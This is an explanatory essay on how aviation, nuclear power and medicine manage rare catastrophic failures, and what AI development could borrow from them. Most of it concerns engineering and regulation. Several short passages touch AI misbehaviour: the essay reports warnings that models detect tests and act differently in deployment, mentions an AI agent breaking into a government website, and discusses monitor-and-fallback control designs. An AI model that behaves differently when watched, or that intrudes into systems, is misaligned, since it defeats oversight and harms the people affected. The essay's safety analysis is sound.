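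The manufacturer must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, would be catastrophic. This usually requires backups, but one cause can disable all of them. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 at 37,000 feet. The crew glided out of the cloud, restarted the engines and landed safely. To guard against such common-cause failures, the FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators' calculations about backups predict real performance imperfectly.

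A backup may also fail without anyone noticing until the main part fails too. Manufacturers should eliminate such hidden failures where practical. For those that remain, one accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1/1,000. If a backup valve fails on average once in 100,000 hours, someone must check it at least every 100 hours.

### Judging the process behind the software

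Backups protect against parts that break at random, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will cause failures, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing aviation software. Testing every state of a complex system is also impossible or impractical. Regulators therefore judge how the developer wrote and checked the software.

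The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the FAA accepts. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that can't affect safety. Rapita Systems lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B and 62 for C. Developers must, for example, connect each piece of code to a written requirement and keep evidence of their tests. The higher levels require more checks by someone other than the person who did the work.

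The stricter levels also require more thorough tests. Suppose a program reverses the engines' thrust if the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has selected reverse. At level C, the tests must run every statement, which a single test with both conditions true might do. At level B, they must also make the decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn.

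None of this measures how often the software will fail. A level A program has gone through a process that regulators consider strict enough for software whose failure could be catastrophic, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

### Downer's explanation of the record

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks why airliners turn out to be about as reliable as predicted when tests and calculations should not be able to predict such extreme reliability. A test resembles real flight only in the ways its designers thought important, and they can't know whether they have missed something. Such omissions matter more as reliability improves, as Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Engineers who want one failure in 10,000 hours must understand events that happen about that often, and to reach one in 100,000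 they must also anticipate events ten times as rare.

Downer argues that aviation relies on experience more than on calculation. Engineers investigate every failure, correct the cause and carry the lesson into the next design. This works only if the next design resembles the last one, so manufacturers delay or give up new materials and technologies that promise large commercial gains. Airlines also fly many nearly identical aircraft, which produces enough experience to learn from. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to provide that experience. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the argument to other technologies whose failure would be catastrophic, such as deep-sea drilling platforms.

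Concorde's safety record supports him. The plane had an unusual design, made fewer than 100,000 commercial flights, and had one fatal crash, in 2000. That is more than ten fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.11 for all airliners in 2025, although a rate based on a single crash is very imprecise.

Some historians of engineering think such doubts matter little in practice. Downer cites Vincenti, who argued that engineers seek what is useful rather than what is true, and Constant, who observed that most technology works most of the time. Downer replies that this is a good defence of ordinary engineering, where occasional failures are acceptable. But claiming that something will almost never fail requires near-certainty, which an approximate understanding can't provide.

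Manufacturers have sometimes changed a great deal at once, which is harder for Downer to explain. The Airbus A320, introduced in 1988, replaced mechanical links between the pilot's controls and much of the aircraft with computers. The Boeing 787, which is about half composite material by weight, flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, in 2025. Downer could fairly answer that engineers had already used both technologies in military aircraft or smaller parts. But that means experience can come from other uses of a technology, which makes aviation's method easier to copy.

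Design also can't explain aviation's whole safety record. Barnett credits pilot training, regulators and accident investigators as well as technology such as collision warnings, and safety differs greatly between countries that fly many of the same models. Self-driving cars show that another industry can gather experience from many similar machines, since Waymo's cars have had plenty of minor crashes to learn from and very few deaths. Downer's argument that calculation has limits is therefore more convincing than his argument that aviation can't be copied.

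### Learning from crashes and near misses

Under the international convention on civil aviation, countries investigate accidents to prevent further ones, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and is independent of the regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the airline.

Many countries fail to report properly on accidents. IATA found that investigators had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa. Completing reports does not by itself make flying safe. The former Soviet countries in IATA's data had the highest completion rate, 81%, but their accident rate was more than ten times North Asia's.

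Crashes are now so rare that investigators also need to learn from near misses. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) describes Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, which studies how investigators at five large airlines and two safety agencies in Britain and Australia learn from these events.

Most near misses leave no wreckage, so investigators depend on the people involved to report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

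The FAA and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting safety problems in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing its findings. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. Without this protection, a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude because of a confusing chart would have good reason to keep quiet, and the chart would continue to confuse other pilots. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. The reports help investigators discover hazards, but they are a poor measure of how common each hazard is, because people choose what to report.

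### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the original 737 in the 1960s, and regulators certified the MAX, which entered service in 2017, as a modification of it. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

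The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should have prevented this design. But Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, which allowed the system to rely on one sensor. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Its simulator tests left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off, and the pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

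The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who approved documents on its behalf, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Late in development, Boeing changed the software so it could move the tail about four times as far, and the FAA engineers responsible for certification did not learn of this. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure in this work, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

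Delegation gives the work to the engineers who know the design best, and the FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing it all itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. But the decision about which matters were safe to delegate depended on a severity class that Boeing had chosen itself. A regulator could check the classes and the assumptions behind them while leaving most of the detailed work to the company.

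After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash. Congress has since required clearer documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots must respond, and the FAA's 2024 guidance reflects this. The guidance still lets manufacturers assume that pilots will act correctly if they can recognise the warning and the workload is reasonable, because nobody has a practical way to calculate the probability of pilot error.

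Downer argues that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but that no rule can define exactly what a light modification is, so much depends on the judgment of people inside the company. He thinks Boeing's culture has deteriorated, and cites the panel that came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, apparently because someone had failed to install its bolts.

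### Machine learning in aircraft

The standards for aviation software are a poor fit for machine learning. A neural network repeats a few simple calculations many times, so a handful of tests may run every line of its code. But its behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and nobody can trace each one to a written requirement.

Regulators have mostly published guidance and plans so far. In a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist people or work alongside them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the training data, the training process and performance on new data. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for developing such systems. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) described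 the standard as still in development this autumn.

They argue that the guidance from aviation, nuclear power and space is converging on one design, in which a learned component may act only when supervised by something independent and better understood. Their company sells a system built this way, so they have an interest in the claim, but the idea is older. In the Simplex architecture, published in 2001, a learned or otherwise unverified controller operates a machine until the machine approaches a safety limit. A simple monitor then switches control to a verified fallback.

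Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet. It can lose at most 50 feet per second, the monitor checks its height every second, and the fallback needs 200 feet to stop a descent. The monitor should switch to the fallback whenever the height is 1,250 feet or less. If the aircraft is just above that at one check, it will be above 1,200 feet at the next, and the fallback will level it off above 1,000. Engineers can verify this without knowing anything about the learned controller.

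The guarantee depends on both the height reading and the fallback working. MCAS was also a fairly simple program that intervened to keep an aircraft within limits, and a false reading made it dangerous. A monitor therefore needs its own backups and sensors that don't fail together.

How much authority software should have is less settled. The FAA began using an AI system to manage airspace in September 2026, but human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. For future pilotless air taxis, the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) proposes that regulators specify which decisions software may make alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may make in an emergency, with human review afterward.

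### What AI lacks and what it could adopt

AI developers have plenty of the experience that reactor designers lack, because one model may answer billions of requests. But they don't have a stable design, since a developer may replace a model within months, and a fault corrected in one version can return in the next. Developers would keep some of what they learned if they turned each serious failure into a permanent test for later models, though such a test catches only failures similar to the original.

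An engineer can estimate the chance that two separate pumps will both fail by multiplying their failure rates. AI developers can't do this as confidently with their safeguards, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Aviation also grew gradually over decades, while a new chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone has studied its rare failures.

Severity classes would be easier to adopt. For the medical question-answering system, an awkward translation might be minor, an unnecessary clinic visit major, and advice that delays emergency care hazardous. A fault that gives thousands of people the same dangerous dose would be catastrophic. The developer could then concentrate independent review and testing on the worst classes. Someone other than the developer should check the classification, or a company could repeat Boeing's mistake.

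Aviation's numerical target would not carry over directly. If a billion people each made ten requests a day, a fatal error in one request per billion would kill about 3,650 people a year. The British regulators' method is more useful because it works backwards from the total harm. If society would accept at most ten such deaths a year, the limit would be one per 365 billion requests. No test could directly confirm a rate that low, which is a reason to keep the system away from some decisions or to require a person's approval.

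The rule for hidden failures is easier to apply to AI. A filter that blocks dangerous advice may stop working without any visible sign. If it fails once every 1,000 hours on average, the aviation rule would require a check every hour. Software could do this by sending the filter messages it should block.

Changing models more slowly would have a bigger drawback. A hospital could keep the same model for years while its staff learned where it goes wrong, but it would miss the improvements in newer models, which break fewer rules and report their confidence more accurately.

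## How nuclear power controls rare disasters

Nuclear engineers can't learn from experience as readily as airlines do, because the world has only about 440 power reactors and a single bad accident can force people out of a district for years. They rely more on layers of protection and on calculating the chances of accidents that have never happened.

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but the waste products in the fuel keep giving off heat, initially at about 6% of full power. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material.

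Defence in depth means having several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, say that an accident at the British reactor at Windscale in 1957 encouraged designers to put multiple barriers between the fuel and the public. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, describe layers with these aims:

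1. Prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Bring abnormal operation back under control.
3. Control the accidents that engineers designed the plant to withstand.
4. Manage worse accidents inside the plant and contain the radioactive material.
5. Protect people outside, for example by evacuating them.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers once designed plants mainly to withstand a fixed list of serious accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a study that instead estimated how often different chains of failures would occur. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) explains that this method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), has three levels. Analysts first estimate how often the reactor core will be damaged, then how often radioactive material will escape as a result, and finally how many people will fall ill or die.

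Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. Diesel generators should then start, but they fail one time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump should cool the fuel, but it fails one time in 50. The crew can then connect a portable pump, but one time in ten they don't manage it soon enough. An event tree traces what happens when each safeguard works or fails. The table shows what would happen over a million reactor-years, for example 1,000 reactors running for 1,000 years.

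| Safeguard | Times needed | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Steam-driven pump | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Portable pump | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The frequency of core damage is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1, or two per million reactor-years. A real assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences.

The calculated rate leaves out any accident sequence that the engineers did not list. Suppose they overlooked a flood that comes once in 1,000 years and has a one-in-ten chance of disabling all three safeguards. The flood adds 100 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, so the true rate is 51 times the calculated one. Better data on the diesel generators would not reveal the mistake.

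The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause disabled both the generators and the steam-driven pump in one out of 1,000 power losses, core damage would be about six times as frequent. Analysts include estimates for such common-cause failures, but they can't always know how high to set them. *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA* (2020) concludes that PRA generally underestimates risk when its assumptions don't match how a reactor works.

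The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had both problems. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off its outside electricity, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the company had settled the height of the seawall and the position of the generators before construction began. The company had known of this path to an accident since 2008, when its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but managers put off acting on it. Three reactors melted down, and explosions at some hampered work on the others. Sornette and colleagues note that PRA is usually done for one reactor at a time.

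### Whether the predictions were right

For common water-cooled reactors, Sornette and colleagues report calculated core-damage rates mostly between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the higher rate implied about one accident. There had been three: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima.

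Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. If accidents occur independently at a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, the probability of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years is 19%, so chance could easily explain the record. At one per 100,000, the probability is only about one in 2,000. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation for the large releases of radioactivity. Their calculated rate was at most one per 100,000 reactor-years, but at least two had occurred. Even at that maximum rate, the probability of two or more was only about 1%.

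Defenders of PRA could reasonably leave out Chernobyl, because its reactor was a Soviet design without a full containment building and these rates describe a different type. According to Wheatley and colleagues, PRA specialists also say that most assessments cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so nobody should compare them with a record that includes a tsunami. This defence of the method is fair, but it also means people living near a plant can't use the figures to judge how likely they are to have to leave home.

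Plants change after each accident, so some experts think past accidents can't predict future ones at all. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns. They compiled data on 174 nuclear accidents that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. The rate of accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s and levelled off after Chernobyl at two or three a year per 1,000 reactors.

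The costs of accidents were extremely unequal, and Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total. Among accidents since 1980, an accident ten times as costly was only about 3.5 times as rare. One disaster can outweigh all the others, so a falling number of accidents is a poor guide to future harm. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None happened, but a single result reveals little about whether a 50% forecast was accurate.

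Raju (2014) goes further in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluding that the record rules out the industry's predictions, though this relies on simplifying assumptions about the probabilities. Predictions for new designs are much harder to check. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites the manufacturer Areva's estimate of one core-damage accident every 1.6 million years per EPR reactor in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. By the rule of three, confirming that estimate would take almost five million reactor-years without an accident, or about 11,000 years with as many reactors as the world has now.

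Near misses provide evidence sooner than meltdowns do. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) recommends using statistics on precursors, events that could have led to core damage, alongside PRA. In the event tree above, a power loss in which the generators and the steam-driven pump both failed would count as a tenth of an accident, because the one remaining safeguard fails one time in ten. Ten such events across the fleet would correspond to about one expected meltdown, even if none had occurred.

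### Whether some accidents are inevitable

On March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down, and a valve that had opened to relieve the pressure stuck open. A control room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the crew thought it had closed while cooling water drained out through it. Because of misleading readings, the crew also believed the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

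Earlier that year, the NRC had moved away from its 1975 study, partly because the study used poor data and left out causes such as earthquakes. Yet Guerra and Khlaaf note that the study had rated this type of accident among the most probable, so the accident restored confidence in PRA as a way to find weaknesses. It also showed that analysts had paid too little attention to what operators know and do.

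In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly that people have no time to step in. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to fix a timetable mistake, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, and extra safeguards add more parts that can interact.

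Perrow also thought that no organisation could run such a system well, because its complexity requires staff on the spot to improvise, while its tight coupling requires them to obey central rules strictly. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" included American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant in California. The researchers found that people in them could switch between following orders and improvising. Carrier crews follow a strict chain of command in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. The crews also train constantly, check one another's work and treat a reported mistake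 as useful information.

These theories are hard to test against each other. If a plant runs safely for 40 years, Perrow's supporters can say that 40 years is too short. If a supposedly reliable organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say that it had stopped being reliable. A fair test would have to rate each organisation before any accident. If the Berkeley group is right, plants of the same design should have very different accident rates depending on how well people run them. If Perrow is right, some accidents should happen however good the management is, and beyond some point adding safeguards should cause more of them.

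The nuclear record partly supports both views. In the data that Sornette and colleagues used, incidents became about 70% rarer after Chernobyl, even though reactors had not become simple. But the proportion of incidents that grew into very costly ones did not clearly change. Perrow's theory also explains fewer disasters than it first seemed to, since he later attributed Chernobyl to bad management rather than unavoidable interactions.

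Near misses provide more evidence than disasters. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found many close calls in its control of nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a test tape led radar operators to report a missile launch from Cuba. The absence of accidental explosions may therefore be partly due to luck.

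Sornette and colleagues offer a simple model of how accidents grow. If an accident has a one in four chance of escalating at each stage, and each escalation multiplies the damage by ten, then an accident that does ten times the damage is only four times as rare, which is close to the real pattern. Halving the number of initial faults would halve the number of disasters, while halving the chance of escalation would cut the number of accidents that escalate three times to an eighth. In this model, spending money to stop small failures from spreading can achieve more than spending the same amount to prevent them.

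### An industry that inspects itself

The Three Mile Island accident also followed a near miss. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and someone noticed the open valve in time. Nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned of the incident, much as United Airlines had warned only its own pilots about the approach to Washington.

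A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Its teams, which include engineers from other plants, typically spend two weeks at a site about every two years. They watch people work, grade the plant and share lessons from faults elsewhere.

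The operators accepted this because one company's accident had hurt all of them. The NRC had temporarily shut other reactors from the same manufacturer, and it kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed until 1985. Another meltdown might have ended the industry. The companies also had little to lose by helping one another, since most sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers.

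INPO can't fine a company or close a plant. It keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but it has told chief executives, in front of one another, how their plants compare, which embarrasses those whose plants do worst. The operators' shared insurer also takes INPO's grades into account. Even so, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. Self-inspection worked there only after this shutdown, when INPO told the company's board that senior management was to blame and its top two executives soon left.

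Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The plants also produced much more electricity, so better operation paid for itself. INPO was only partly responsible, because the NRC also brought in new rules and operators began training on full-scale simulators. Inspections also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

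### Who bears the risk and who gets the power

People who live near a reactor may not use its electricity. Fukushima Daiichi supplied the Tokyo region, but about 150,000 people who lived near the plant and bought their power from a different company had to leave their homes after the 2011 accident.

Taxpayers carry some of the risk too. American operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, but the law caps the total at about $16 billion and leaves Congress to decide what happens beyond that. Japan's government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at over 20 trillion yen, many times the American limit. A cap makes it possible to insure a reactor, but operators then don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

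Nuclear power has not spread as widely as aviation. About 30 countries use it, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Safety rules are part of the reason, since changes that regulators demand during construction cause delays while interest on the loans builds up. Devanney, a critic of the NRC who once taught probability at MIT, complains that PRA alone takes millions of hours of work a year. But the rules can't explain everything. American orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, mainly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

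Strict rules can also cause deaths. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution, so a rule that stops a reactor may do harm if a coal plant replaces it. Regulators of a medical AI system could do similar harm by withholding it from people who have no doctor.

### Loosening nuclear rules to power AI

AI companies now want nuclear electricity for their data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf report that the companies are seeking 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. In May 2025 the White House ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider two principles of radiation protection.

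The first principle is the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe minimum. If 100 millisieverts of radiation adds half a percentage point to someone's risk of fatal cancer, then one millisievert adds 0.005 points, which would mean 50 deaths among a million people who each received that dose. The second principle, ALARA, follows from the first and requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit.

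Critics say the evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts is weak. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have considered this evidence for decades and still prefer assuming harm to any alternative. They also object to using language models to draft licensing documents, because preparing a licence application is supposed to make engineers think through why a plant is safe. Both support nuclear energy, and Guerra says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that it is safe "because we make it safe".

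The NRC's chairman argues in POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026) that removing ALARA replaces vague expectations with clear dose thresholds without lowering safety standards. Clear thresholds are easier to enforce, but whether they protect people equally well depends on where the NRC sets them. By September 2026 the agency had proposed nearly all of the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

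Some proposals would model an AI regulator on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress made the commission independent, but a White House office has overseen its rules since February 2025. A government that wants faster AI development could use the same kind of oversight to put pressure on an AI regulator.

### Nuclear power as a model for AI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, announced in an essay that he had left the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wants AI companies to have layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee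 says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presents the essay as a call for regulation, though a company could adopt these practices without a new law.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in Live Science the same month, Bhardwaj argues for self-regulation. He calls AI companies hostages of one another because one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest to follow. He sees the nuclear industry as a blueprint but says government regulation remains essential. INPO's history supports him on both points. But AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO, since they compete for the same customers and have more to lose by letting a rival's engineers inspect their work.

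Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The works on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic. Some propose requiring developers to show that risks are below a set limit before going ahead, as nuclear operators must. Many authors also point out that AI has far more uses than a reactor, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to track than uranium. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because people can also learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

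The most important difference is that AI has no agreed list of fault paths. Nuclear engineers know they must prevent fuel from overheating and radioactive material from escaping, and they can work backwards from those outcomes. A general-purpose AI model could give thousands of patients the wrong dose, help someone attack a power grid, or break into a government website, as an AI agent did in Australia. Each of these harms would begin differently and need different safeguards, and users keep finding new uses for a model after its release. Leaving one path out of the event tree made the answer wrong by a factor of 51, and nobody knows how many paths would be missing from an analysis of a general-purpose model.

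The failure probabilities are also unstable. A valve can't detect a test, but Robinson warns that AI models are getting better at doing so and may behave differently in real use, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Attackers can also make a filter's rare failures frequent.

Khlaaf draws a different lesson in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, which is that small failures can combine into a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators therefore check every component, down to the concrete. Some people in the AI industry want strict licences for future systems but treat the harms of present ones as too minor to regulate, whereas a nuclear engineer would study those harms for signs of something worse.

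Event trees can still work for one well-defined danger in one setting. Suppose a hospital's AI system suggests a dangerous dose once in 10,000 prescriptions, the program that limits doses misses one in 100 of those, and a pharmacist misses one in ten of the doses the program misses. A dangerous dose would reach a patient once in ten million prescriptions. It would happen more often if a wrong weight in the patient's record misled both the program and the pharmacist.

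## How medicine tests and monitors treatments and devices

An event tree is useful only if someone knows how a system can fail. Doctors often don't know this even about treatments they use every day. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthesia since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about how it causes unconsciousness, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Regulators approve such drugs on evidence of what happens to the people who take them. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers either, so medicine is a promising model for AI.

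### How a drug gets approved

After laboratory and animal studies, a company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, it looks for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, estimates that about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get through phase 3. About 6% therefore pass all three, and about three quarters fail in the first two phases, before more than a few hundred people have taken them.

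Phase 3 trials usually assign patients to treatments at random. To see why, suppose doctors give a useless drug mostly to patients who are less ill. Of 200 patients, 100 have a mild form of a disease that kills 10% of them, and 100 have a severe form that kills 40%. If 80 mild and 20 severe patients get the drug, 16 of those 100 will die, compared with 34 of the 100 who don't get it, so the drug will seem to halve the death rate. If a coin toss decides who gets it, each group will have about 50 patients of each kind and about 25 deaths. An analyst could correct for severity if the records include it, but randomisation also balances, on average, differences that nobody has recorded.

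Trials can also expose a treatment that improves a measurement but harms the patient. People with extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt and colleagues (1991) randomly assigned 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to receive either a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A benchmark score is a similar stand-in for what people want from an AI system, and the trial by Bean and colleagues showed that it can be a poor one.

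Regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its harms for a stated use. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children when doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use for which regulators could weigh benefits against harms. American law defines a medical device largely by its maker's stated purpose, so a chatbot sold as a general assistant mostly falls outside the FDA's rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

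Even a large trial can miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the trial shows only that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million users. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after approval. These reports reveal strange reactions more readily than a rise in common illnesses. For example, the FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999, and few doctors would have blamed a painkiller when an elderly patient had a heart attack. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reports the decisive evidence, which came from a trial of whether the drug prevented bowel growths. Among about 2,600 people, 46 on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The manufacturer withdrew the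 drug in 2004, after millions of people had taken it. If a chatbot made slightly more patients put off seeing a doctor, the effect would be just as hard to notice, because some patients put it off anyway.

### The lighter route for AI devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market without a trial of this kind. About 97% of those on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, the maker usually does this by comparing the software's answers with known diagnoses on stored images.

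Clearing a device because it is equivalent to an earlier one makes sense for a tool that measures the size of an organ while a radiologist looks on. A trial lasting years would cost more than the tool could save, and the software would be out of date by the end. But equivalence can be a loose standard. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced these chains of comparison in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* and found that more than a third of the AI devices originated from devices without AI. Small losses can also add up along a chain. If each device is one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, the difference is too small to matter at any step, but the eleventh device is ten points less sensitive than the first.

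Buyers often can't check how well a device works for their own patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

### AI in breast screening

Some developers and hospitals do run proper trials. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, the X-ray used in breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

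The team checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The difference in cancers could have been due to chance, but the results were enough to show that detection had not fallen. For the whole trial, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading work in the AI group.

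The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Counting only the cancers found at screening would not have been enough, because some of them might never have caused trouble, while dangerous ones could have been missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the number of cases. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

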